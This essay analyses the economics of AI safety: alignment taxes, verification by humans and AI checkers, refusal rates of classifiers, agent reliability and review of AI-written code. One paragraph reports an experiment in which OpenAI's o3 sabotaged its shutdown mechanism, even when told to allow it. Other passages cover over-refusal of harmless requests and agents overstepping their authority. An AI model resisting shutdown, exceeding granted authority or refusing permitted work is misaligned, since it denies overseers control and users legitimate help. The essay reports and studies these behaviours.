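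Weak links can also make protection valuable even when it adds nothing to everyday output. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because an attacker needs to break only one. For example, someone could use AI to hack the financial system. Preventing such an attack avoids a loss but does not shift the production frontier.

### When AI checks AI

Catalini and colleagues accept that firms will use AI to check AI. The cost of verification is then the lower of two costs, that of human review and that of the computing power for an automatic check. As computing power becomes cheaper, the cost of automatic checks falls almost to zero, and nearly all AI work appears to be verifiable.

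A checker may miss errors that it shares with the system it checks, especially if both learned from similar data. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A checker that catches 90 percent of the errors lets 5 through. If it misses half of the errors because it shares them, and catches 90 percent of the rest, it lets 27 or 28 through. The firm would record 1,000 checked answers in both cases.

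The imperfect checker still removes almost half of the errors in this example. It does harm only if the firm becomes overconfident and, for instance, dismisses its human reviewers or uses the answers for more dangerous purposes. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors make AI behaviour drift away from human intentions much faster, but they don't estimate how many errors two systems share. Some automatic checks, such as running the code or verifying each line of a proof, largely avoid shared errors, although they can test only what their designers thought to specify.

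The economic importance of human verification also depends on how it is defined. Catalini and colleagues count a check as routine work, which AI can do, once people can turn it into a measurable test. Human verification is whatever checking remains. It will always need scarce experts, but there could be too little of it to hold back the economy. Restrepo (2025), whose model Catalini and colleagues dispute, assumes that AI will eventually do every task that limits growth, after which output grows with computing power.

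### Reliable systems with the wrong goal

A system can complete its tasks reliably and still do things its users don't want. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schlatter and others in which OpenAI's o3 model, while working on mathematics problems, sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100 runs. A customer who counted only the completed problems would not have noticed the sabotage.

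Spending that makes a product more reliable may therefore do little to prevent a catastrophe, and could even increase the danger if people trust the product with more power. Better systems can also make people less careful. Athey and colleagues (2020), whom Catalini and colleagues cite, showed that workers may put less effort into finding relevant information when an AI often makes the decisions. An organisation may then do better by leaving decisions to people or investing less in the AI's reliability.

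Catalini and colleagues treat alignment, τ, as something that needs constant maintenance. It rises with the share of human time that goes into steering and checking, *T*, and falls as the measurability gap, *G*, widens. If neither changes, alignment settles at

τ = *T*/(*T* + η*G*),

where η measures how quickly the AI drifts away from what people want when they can't check it. With *T* = 0.2, *G* = 0.4 and η = 0.5, for example, alignment settles at 50 percent. If the gap doubles, it falls to 33 percent. If people stop steering and checking altogether while the gap stays at 0.4, alignment halves about every three and a half years.

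These numbers are invented, but they show why only part of safety spending can count as investment in this model. Expert hours spent on oversight are a running cost. Research that lowers η has a more lasting effect because it makes systems behave better even where nobody can check them, for example by falling back on a cautious default when they are uncertain.

### Alignment windfalls

The essay *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects will both help align powerful future AI and increase its profits. Competition pushes companies to cut an alignment tax like any other inefficiency, but a windfall gives them a commercial reason to do the safety work.

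The essay also describes safety work that costs more than it earns. Preventing an AI system from doing unsafe things while it explores the real world is more expensive than letting it explore freely. A system that acquires resources and colludes with other AI systems may be more profitable in the short term than one that avoids seeking power, although people may lose control of it in the long term.

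*The case for a negative alignment tax* makes the stronger claim that alignment has made virtually all leading models more capable. Its example is OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, which is far more useful than its base version, a model trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

A comment on *The case for a negative alignment tax* separates the cost of creating a model from the cost of using it. Training on human feedback may bring a net benefit because raters reward both helpful and ethical behaviour. But users lose something each time a model refuses a request. The commenter also doubts that training a model only to be helpful would make it less capable. If that is right, GPT-4 should be compared with an equally well-trained model that learned only to be helpful, rather than with the base model. That comparison might show a small tax where the essay finds a gain.

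*Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* offers further examples. In one, a model checks its own chain of reasoning and gives more correct answers without any extra training. This may be a windfall, but the model has to do the additional checking for every question. In another, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) trained a set of models to balance goals such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. These models did better on all of these measures than models trained with earlier methods. The essay concludes that developers don't have to sacrifice one goal for another, but this holds only while better methods are still available. The method aims for models on the frontier between those goals, where more harmlessness means less of something else.

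A reputation for safety can raise a company's profits by attracting customers from its rivals, without increasing total output. According to *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk*, governments can also make safer methods the more profitable choice by taxing unsafe ones. Such a tax changes what companies earn from each method, but not how much they can produce with it.

### The conditions for a shift of the frontier

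Safety spending raises productive capacity if unreliability limits how much AI output people can use, if the improvement lasts, and if it costs less than the usable output it adds. In the invented case with 200 units of AI labour, doubling verification capacity added 14.5 units of output because experts could not check all the work. It would have added nothing if they could already check everything.

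Suppose a new verification tool produces that gain. If the gain starts at *g* a year and shrinks by a fraction δ each year as AI systems change, and if people discount the future at a rate *r*, its total value is approximately

*g*/(*r* + δ).

With a discount rate of 5 percent, an annual gain that starts at 14.5 units and shrinks by 20 percent a year is worth 58 units today. If it shrinks by 50 percent a year, it is worth only about 26. A tool that costs 40 units is a good investment in the first case but not in the second, unless it also prevents enough losses to make up the difference.

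Catalini and colleagues recommend monitoring tools that reveal mistakes sooner, simulated practice to build experience, and stricter liability for damage. All three would increase the share of AI work that firms verify, but they affect the frontier differently. The reviewer who earns $100 an hour can check tasks with a feedback delay of up to 20 hours for $400. Tools that halve the delay would let the reviewer check tasks that used to have a 40-hour delay, still for $400. Doubling the reviewer's experience would have the same effect if the wage didn't rise. Both changes shift the frontier if they cost less than they add.

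Stricter liability could make the firm willing to spend $800, which would also pay for checking the 40-hour tasks. But each of those checks would still cost twice as much, because the firm would have no better way of doing them. Liability moves the firm along its existing frontier towards more verification. Society can still be better off if the firm had been ignoring damage to other people.

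## Whether making a model safer makes it less useful

Training an AI model to behave well can make it either more useful or less useful, depending on the training and the task. In one experiment, such training halved a model's scores on reasoning tests. In another, people preferred a small model with such training to a model more than 100 times its size without it.

### From a 2019 talk to InstructGPT

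Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, points out that nobody has a reason to use an unaligned system if the tax is zero.

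*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) was an early attempt to measure how much usefulness a model loses when it is made safer. It compared models with and without a prompt that encouraged them to be helpful, honest and harmless. On one set of tests, small models did much worse with the prompt, but models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) did better. On a language test called Lambada, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt.

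In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI started with GPT-3, a model that predicts text. They hired 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's attempts, trained a second model to predict those rankings, and used its predictions to reward GPT-3. Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 model of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons. On tasks that required using only a given text, such as summarising it, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

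InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and translation. The researchers recovered much of this loss by also training it on the kind of text used to train GPT-3, and raters liked the answers just as much. The common-sense score rose above GPT-3's, but the reading comprehension and translation scores remained somewhat lower. Training the largest InstructGPT model this way took 1.6 percent as much computing as training GPT-3.

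The falling scores are a poor measure of usefulness to customers, because the tests mostly covered classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of what customers did with the models. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57 percent. The raters' preference, in turn, is weak evidence of safety. InstructGPT wrote about 25 percent less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful answers, no less without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxic text. Much of the benefit came from following instructions better, whatever the instructions were.

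*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that training on human feedback severely lowered the scores of small models but improved those of large ones on questions without worked examples. It also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, which an average test score can hide.

### Four different costs

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, divided the alignment tax into lost performance, development costs and delay. Performance can suffer in several ways, so it helps to separate four quantities.

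| Cost | Usual measure | What a customer notices |
|---|---|---|
| Lower test scores | Percentage points | More wrong answers |
| Extra computing | Percent more per request | Higher prices or slower answers |
| Refused legitimate requests | Percent of harmless requests | No answer |
| Delay | Months | A later release |

A developer can sometimes make up for a safer model's weaker performance by using more computing. If the safer model has to answer every question twice to match the original, the computing doubles, which Leike calls a 100 percent tax. If it needs four attempts on one task in ten, the three extra attempts add 30 percent. (Leike gives 40 percent, which also counts the first attempt.) Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one is best, and they don't help a user whose request the safeguards block every time.

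Aligning a model can take less time as a developer gains experience. According to Leike, OpenAI needed about nine months to align GPT-3 but later only three, because it could reuse data and software. He guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. The figure for computing alone was 1.6 percent, but his estimate also includes researchers' time and payments to contractors.

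### Safety training and reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave one such model, s1.1-32B, further training on 1,000 harmful questions to compare two sets of training examples. DirectRefusal contains the same short reasoning before each refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought. They tested mathematics and PhD-level science.

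| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model, s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal eliminated almost all harmful answers, but the model then did worse on these tests than it had before learning to reason. Repeating the same brief thoughts 1,000 times may have taught it to think too little about other questions too.

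The loss of usefulness also differed between models. Another model, DeepSeek32B, lost only 1 point on the science test with SafeChain, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost 8 points, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

These results are a poor guide to how much ability a model would lose in careful safety training. The DirectRefusal training took about ten minutes on eight chips and included no general data to preserve the model's other skills. DeepSeek, by contrast, describes a final training stage for its R1 model that trains helpfulness, harmlessness and reasoning together.

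Losses can also be concentrated in one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) repeated the same training on human preferences eight times with different random starting points. Average scores fell by 30 points on routing, 3.5 points on producing structured data, and 0.55 points on extracting information. The last drop is too small to distinguish from chance. The average loss across the three tasks was about 11 points, which is not close to the loss on any of them.

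### Methods that reduce the loss

Researchers disagree about whether making a model safer must reduce its performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as an inevitable sacrifice of general performance. *SAVeR²* (2026) counts only a measured fall in reasoning performance as a tax, so the tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves. The second definition is more useful because an experiment can show whether there is a tax.

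Several methods try to stop safety training from changing what a model's other skills depend on. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that uses a small set of general tasks to find the parameter changes that would affect those skills, then removes that part of each safety update. Compared with ordinary two-stage training, the method raised the average gain across the paper's tests from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for one small model and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for another. The average includes safety tests, so it doesn't show how much of the lost capability the method recovered.

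*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* takes a similar approach. According to Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, its performance losses were below 1 percent on most tests, with exceptions in mathematics and coding. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) instead adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data, and reports a marginal effect on general capabilities.

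A method that provides the same safety with a smaller loss of usefulness shifts the production frontier outward, and other developers can reuse it. The remaining losses seem small in many cases, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that even the better methods it reviews still cause a slight loss.

### Young's geometric account

In *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, Young (2026) proposes a mathematical explanation for why the tax differs so much between tasks. A model represents information as long lists of numbers, which one can treat as points in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes that moving these points in one direction makes the model safer and that moving them in other directions makes it better at particular tasks. Training can move them only a limited distance, *B*.

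The tax rate is

τ = ‖*P*v‖²,

where v is a safety direction of length 1 and *P* projects it onto the space of the capability directions. The projection is like a shadow, and τ is the square of the shadow's length. With a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α. The greatest possible safety gain, Δ*S*, for a given change in capability, Δ*C*, is then

Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²).

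The table applies this formula in two dimensions, with *B* = 10.

| Angle between safety and capability | Tax rate, τ | Change in capability at the greatest safety gain (10) | Safety gain with capability unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.25 | +5 | 8.7 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 120° | 0.25 | −5 | 8.7 |
| 150° | 0.75 | −8.7 | 5 |
| 180° | 1 | −10 | 0 |

At 120 degrees, a developer who wants the greatest safety gain, 10 units, loses 5 units of capability. Settling for 8.7 units of safety avoids the whole loss. Methods like that of Sun and colleagues aim for this kind of compromise, although they work with parameters rather than representations.

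The tax rate, τ, is a squared projection, so it doesn't show whether making a model safer makes it more or less capable. τ is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, but the change that most improves safety raises capability at 60 degrees and lowers it at 120. Young writes that any safety gain requires a capability loss when τ is 1. This is true at 180 degrees, but τ is also 1 at 0 degrees, where safety and capability rise together. A developer therefore needs to know the angle as well as the tax rate.

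In Young's theory, part of the tax shrinks as models grow, because larger models have more dimensions in which to keep unrelated skills apart. A hundred capabilities unrelated to safety add on average about 0.1 to the tax rate in a space of 1,000 dimensions and 0.01 in one of 10,000. The rest of the tax remains at any size, because some useful skills rely on the same knowledge as harmful ones. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same abilities as manipulation.

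The theory assumes that safety and capability behave linearly in the model's representations, at least for small changes, and that the developer has found the right safety direction. It describes average requests, not deliberate attacks. Young reports no experiment and calls the theory's agreement with earlier findings retrospective, since other theories of this type would fit them too. Testing the theory would require measuring the tax on each task in small and large versions of the same model. The bonuses that large models showed in 2021 and 2022 fit the theory, but the instructions may simply have confused the small models.

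*The Geometry of Forgetting* analyses the reverse problem, in which adapting an aligned model to a new task damages its alignment. In its approximation, the damage grows with the square of the change, so a change twice as large in the same direction does four times the damage.

### Wrongful refusals

Some safeguards leave the model unchanged and screen requests and answers with a classifier, a program that sorts them into harmless and dangerous. One way these safeguards can reduce usefulness is by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's original system raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percent. Anthropic's earlier announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the increase on customer traffic as statistically insignificant.

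Safety classifiers can hinder specialists much more than the average customer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the technical paper on the original system, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26 percent of those in a PhD-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes but needed more computing power.

Refusal rates also vary widely between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested three of Anthropic's models on judging whether biological sequences were hazardous. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to assess 37.6 percent of the benign sequences and Claude Opus 4.8 only 6.6 percent, although they declined similar shares of the toxin sequences (83 and 76 percent). Sonnet's extra refusals therefore added little or no caution. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined almost no benign sequences, but it rarely declined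 any sequence, so its low rate does not show better judgment.

### The running cost of safeguards

Anthropic's original classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7 percent, while the newer system adds about 1 percent. The newer system uses a simple probe, which builds on interpretability research, to read computations the model already performs. It passes only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. In a month of use, the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless queries, and Anthropic reports that it also protects better than the original.

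If both overhead figures applied to the same traffic, the same machines could answer about 23 percent more harmless requests with the newer safeguards than with the original ones. This is a measured case of safety research moving the production frontier outward, although the figures are the company's own. The research reduced the computing that safeguards need, but it did not make a protected model more productive than an unprotected one.

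Other safeguards cost much more. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined a guardrail that can call the model up to four times per query. This guardrail typically raised costs by 10 to 130 percent, and by roughly 40 percent for the median model. Another guardrail refused 76 to 100 percent of benign requests in one setting, which made the model almost useless there, however little computing the guardrail used.

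### A tax that changes with capability

A single percentage can't describe the cost of safety if more capable AI needs different safety work. A safety tax function gives the required safety spending, as a share of capability spending, at each level of capability. In a simple version, a developer that has spent *C* on capability needs to have spent *F* + *rC* on safety, so the tax is

*F*/*C* + *r*.

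Here *F* is the cost of a one-time solution and *r* is a permanent cost that grows with the technology. The following figures are invented.

| Capability spending so far | One-time solution (*F* = 20, *r* = 0) | Permanent cost (*F* = 0, *r* = 5%) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% |

The tax falls towards zero as the technology grows if the solution is one-time, but never falls if the cost is purely permanent. Anthropic's classifiers combine the two, since the company developed the cheaper design once but has to run it on every request.

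The need for safety work probably changes less smoothly than this curve suggests. Weak systems need little, and the requirement may jump when a new capability makes old methods fail. Leike expects this to happen when models do work that people struggle to evaluate. A developer that always spends 5 percent on safety may then spend more than it needs for years and far too little when the requirement peaks. Competing companies would also find it hard to coordinate a response to a short, sudden peak. The whole curve is higher if people accept less risk.

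### Which effects have good measurements

The best-supported drawbacks are that narrow training in refusal lowers reasoning scores, and that screening uses computing power and wrongly refuses some requests. The best-supported benefit comes from training on human preferences, which customers value whether or not it lowers the risk of catastrophe. These findings cover only part of AI safety. The experiments on reasoning and on removing overlapping updates used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and a large developer that trains for safety and capability together may see different effects.

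*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that studies of the tax measure different things, and calls for testing safety, user preference and usefulness on the same models. Even these tests would not measure the value of refused requests, because a refusal rate counts an idle question the same as one that a laboratory's work depends on.

The largest gap concerns AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by changing files or making purchases. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that a safe agent must do its task, stay within the authority it was given and resist hostile control. Tests that record only whether a model refuses or complies do not measure whether it stays within its authority, so an agent could pass even if it deleted a customer's account while carrying out a harmless request. The paper also cites an account-deletion experiment in which a model trained to resist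 attacks was less safe than the original, so developers cannot assume that more safety training does no harm.

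## Whether unreliability limits the use of AI output

More reliable AI raises output only where errors, or the fear of them, keep people from using its work. The best data come from software development, where developers have accepted far more AI-written code while closely checking less of it. The case that reliability raises output is stronger for agents that work unsupervised, because nobody catches their errors before they take effect.

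### How reliable agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They separate reliability from accuracy, the share of tasks an agent completes, and divide it into four dimensions:

- consistency, or whether repeated attempts at a task have the same result,
- robustness, or whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails or a user rephrases the request,
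- predictability, or whether the agent's stated confidence shows when it is likely to fail, and
- safety, or how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

The agents attempted 165 research tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made a fifth of the tool calls fail.

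For each task, the consistency of the outcome is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose two agents are each 90 percent accurate. One always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the tenth, so its average consistency is 1. The other has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, so its average consistency is 0.64. An employer can safely give the first agent the nine tasks it always completes, but has to check everything the second one does.

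Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability, which averages the first three dimensions, improved only slightly. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Newer models estimated their average chance of success better, but on GAIA they were generally no better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, and some were worse. Users therefore can't rely on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. The newest models broke fewer rules in the airline tasks, where wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation.

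Usable output can rise even when a reliability score stays flat. An agent that always fails a task has a perfect consistency score of 1, and if it improves until it succeeds half the time, its score falls to 0. The results also come from only two tests, with one software setup for each.

Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, because a person reviews their work before it takes effect. They also cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including the effort of checking, was the most common concern about AI. The study's finding is weak evidence that unreliability limits use, since people may worry about errors and still use AI every day.

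Outside checks can greatly improve an agent's results when the requirements are easy to specify. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agents' failures. In one test, which asked for travel plans that met many conditions, GPT-4 succeeded only 0.6 percent of the time. Later reasoning models reached about 10 percent, and the best combination of such models with outside checking programs reached about 65 percent.

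### METR's two time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. It fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it predicts success 80 percent of the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the agent takes.

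Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives both horizons for several models, from METR's data as of October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10 |

Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon more than doubled, while the 80 percent horizon grew by about 43 percent. This suggests that the newer model can sometimes do much harder tasks but can reliably do only slightly harder ones.

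The measurements are too uncertain to show that the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is widening. For Opus 4.6, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 50 percent horizon and from 27 to 170 minutes for the 80 percent horizon. In a March analysis, METR (2026) found that other reasonable ways of fitting the data mostly lower recent 50 percent horizons and often raise the 80 percent ones, which would narrow the gap. METR also describes the long-run trends in the two horizons as very similar.

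Many uses require more than 80 percent reliability. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Extending the curve through the two figures for Opus 4.6 gives a 90 percent horizon of about 18 minutes and a 95 percent horizon of about 5 minutes. But the curve may have the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Shortening a task within that range may therefore barely improve the chance of success.

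A low success rate can also reflect missing ability rather than inconsistency. On tasks near GPT-5's 50 percent horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew which tasks the model always completes could give it those tasks without any improvement in reliability, but would need a more capable model for the tasks that always fail.

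Unlike most paid work, METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result. In its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam uses OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that the horizons for real work inside those companies are far shorter than the benchmarks imply.

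### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

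The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Part of that increase came from changes that affected everyone at the company. He et al. compare each developer with others at the company in the same month, and their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. The median pull request also became larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

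The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of developers who reviewed code grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The table applies the human review shares to every 100 pull requests at the start.

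| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Without a human review | 11 | 99 |

Reviewers handled more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the number that received no human review rose about ninefold. A shortage of human checking therefore didn't stop the company from using AI-written code. The company relied more on automatic checks and accepted less human scrutiny.

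The available measures show no sudden fall in quality. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss undiscovered security flaws and code that becomes expensive to maintain. Catalini and colleagues' model gives unverified work no value, which seems too pessimistic for this company, although their warning about hidden damage could still be right.

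Human review slowed some of the work. AI-written pull requests took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests of the same size by the same author in the same month. By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than human ones, possibly because developers give agents narrower tasks.

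Other companies and projects also use AI-written code with little review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests at 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no detected AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted ones. By June 2026, reviewers wrote less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024, whether or not the author had used AI. In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

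### From code to releases and downloads

Much of the extra code written with AI has not led to new releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because current developers who seemed not to use AI might have been using it secretly. The table shows the increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, first for tools that only complete code as the developer types and then for those tools combined with coding agents.

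| | Code completion only | Code completion and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +1,630% |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | +36% | +180% |
| Pull requests opened | +11% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The figures for code completion imply an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use. AI-written code is therefore a poor substitute for the human work that turns it into a finished product. But that human work includes planning, testing and deciding what to publish as well as checking for errors, and the study doesn't measure how much each contributes.

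The number of releases may also understate the gain. A team that publishes a new version every month would show no increase in releases even if each version contained twice as many improvements.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores, where about 100,000 new iPhone apps appeared in April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before early 2025. The number of new Android apps and Chrome browser extensions also increased. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the three stores.

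The share of new iPhone apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79 to 86 percent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps mostly fail to reach users. But if the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 percent, the number with at least ten ratings still rises by a third. Some of the additional apps may therefore have found a small audience.

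The flat usage could be due to low quality or to users being slow to find the apps, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Better reliability would help if the apps crash or lose data, but it would do little for a working app that nobody needs or a useful one that people can't find among thousands of others. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and demand for that software may be quite different.

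### Why firms hold back

Adoption is growing rapidly, but most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, according to Carollo and colleagues. Distrust of AI could explain both this light use and AI's small effect on national productivity, but so could a lack of skills, AI's high price, little demand for more output, legal obstacles, or firms not yet having reorganised their work.

There is good evidence that the benefits take time. In He and colleagues' study, output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and doubled after about nine months. The company had few of the usual obstacles, since it paid for the tools without limits and encouraged experiments. The developers may have gained from practice and new ways of working, and also from better models that arrived during the same months. He and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

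Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that better models, more than practice, explain the later gains. Among developers who adopted Anthropic's Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits levelled off, then rose sharply after the company released Claude Opus 4.5. Developers who adopted code completion in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change, showed no later rise. If practice were the main cause, their gains should have grown too. But code completion is a much simpler tool than an agent, so there may have been less to learn.

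Old software can also be an obstacle. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI raised output by about 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. The newer collections also use more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

Cost was a minor obstacle at this company but might matter more elsewhere. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. At 44.3 pull requests a month, $856 is about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with the cost of an engineer's time. A firm with lower wages, or with tasks worth only a few dollars each, might reasonably decide against using Claude Code.

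Legal obstacles can be hard to separate from unreliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite a Canadian tribunal's decision that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers. Fewer errors would reduce that liability, and so make firms more willing to use a chatbot. But if a rule requires a qualified person to sign a document, a more reliable AI system doesn't remove that requirement.

### A trial that would measure the effect

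Researchers could measure how much unreliability limits use by offering comparable customers the same model with different levels of reliability or assurance. They could, for example, assign customers to these versions at random.

| Version | Errors | Who pays for errors | What a comparison with the standard version measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Usual number | Customer | – |
| More reliable | Fewer | Customer | The effect of fewer errors |
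| Guaranteed | Usual number | Seller | The effect of customers' fear of losses |
| Labelled | Usual number, with likely errors marked | Customer | The effect of knowing what to check |

All versions would need the same price, speed and ability to do difficult tasks, or customers might use one more because it is cheaper or more capable. The trial should assign whole teams to a version, because colleagues review one another's work, and it should last longer than the nine months that developers in He and colleagues' study needed to double their output. The researchers would also have to count errors found later. If they counted only accepted work, a guarantee that made customers careless would look like a gain in output.

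The trial would have to detect a fairly small effect. In the first section's example, a company that raises safety spending from 5 to 10 percent of its resources breaks even if the usable share of its output rises by about 5.6 percent. Estimates by He and colleagues of the effect of adopting AI range from about 14 to 42 percent, depending on the statistical method, so a similar study without random assignment could easily miss an effect this small. If the logarithm of output has a standard deviation of 0.5 across developers, a trial would need about 1,300 developers in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5.6 percent effect, and more if it assigned whole teams instead of individuals.

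None of the studies described here meets these conditions. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability but not how much people use the agents. The travel-planning test varied the amount of checking by adding outside checkers, but it had no customers. Demirer and colleagues observed the same developers before and after Opus 4.5, but a new model can be both more capable and more reliable. They also found that releases rose by 29 percent among Claude Code users and hardly at all among users of two other agents, but different kinds of developers may have chosen each tool.

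The company that He and colleagues studied came closest to testing whether unreliability limits the use of AI output, because it greatly increased automated checking while its developers used AI to write code. But the volume of code was already rising, so the study can't show how much code the company would have accepted without the extra checks. If the company had first introduced automated review in a randomly chosen half of its projects, it could have compared how much code each half merged and how many faults appeared later.

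## What the paused training and cancelled release of 2026 cost

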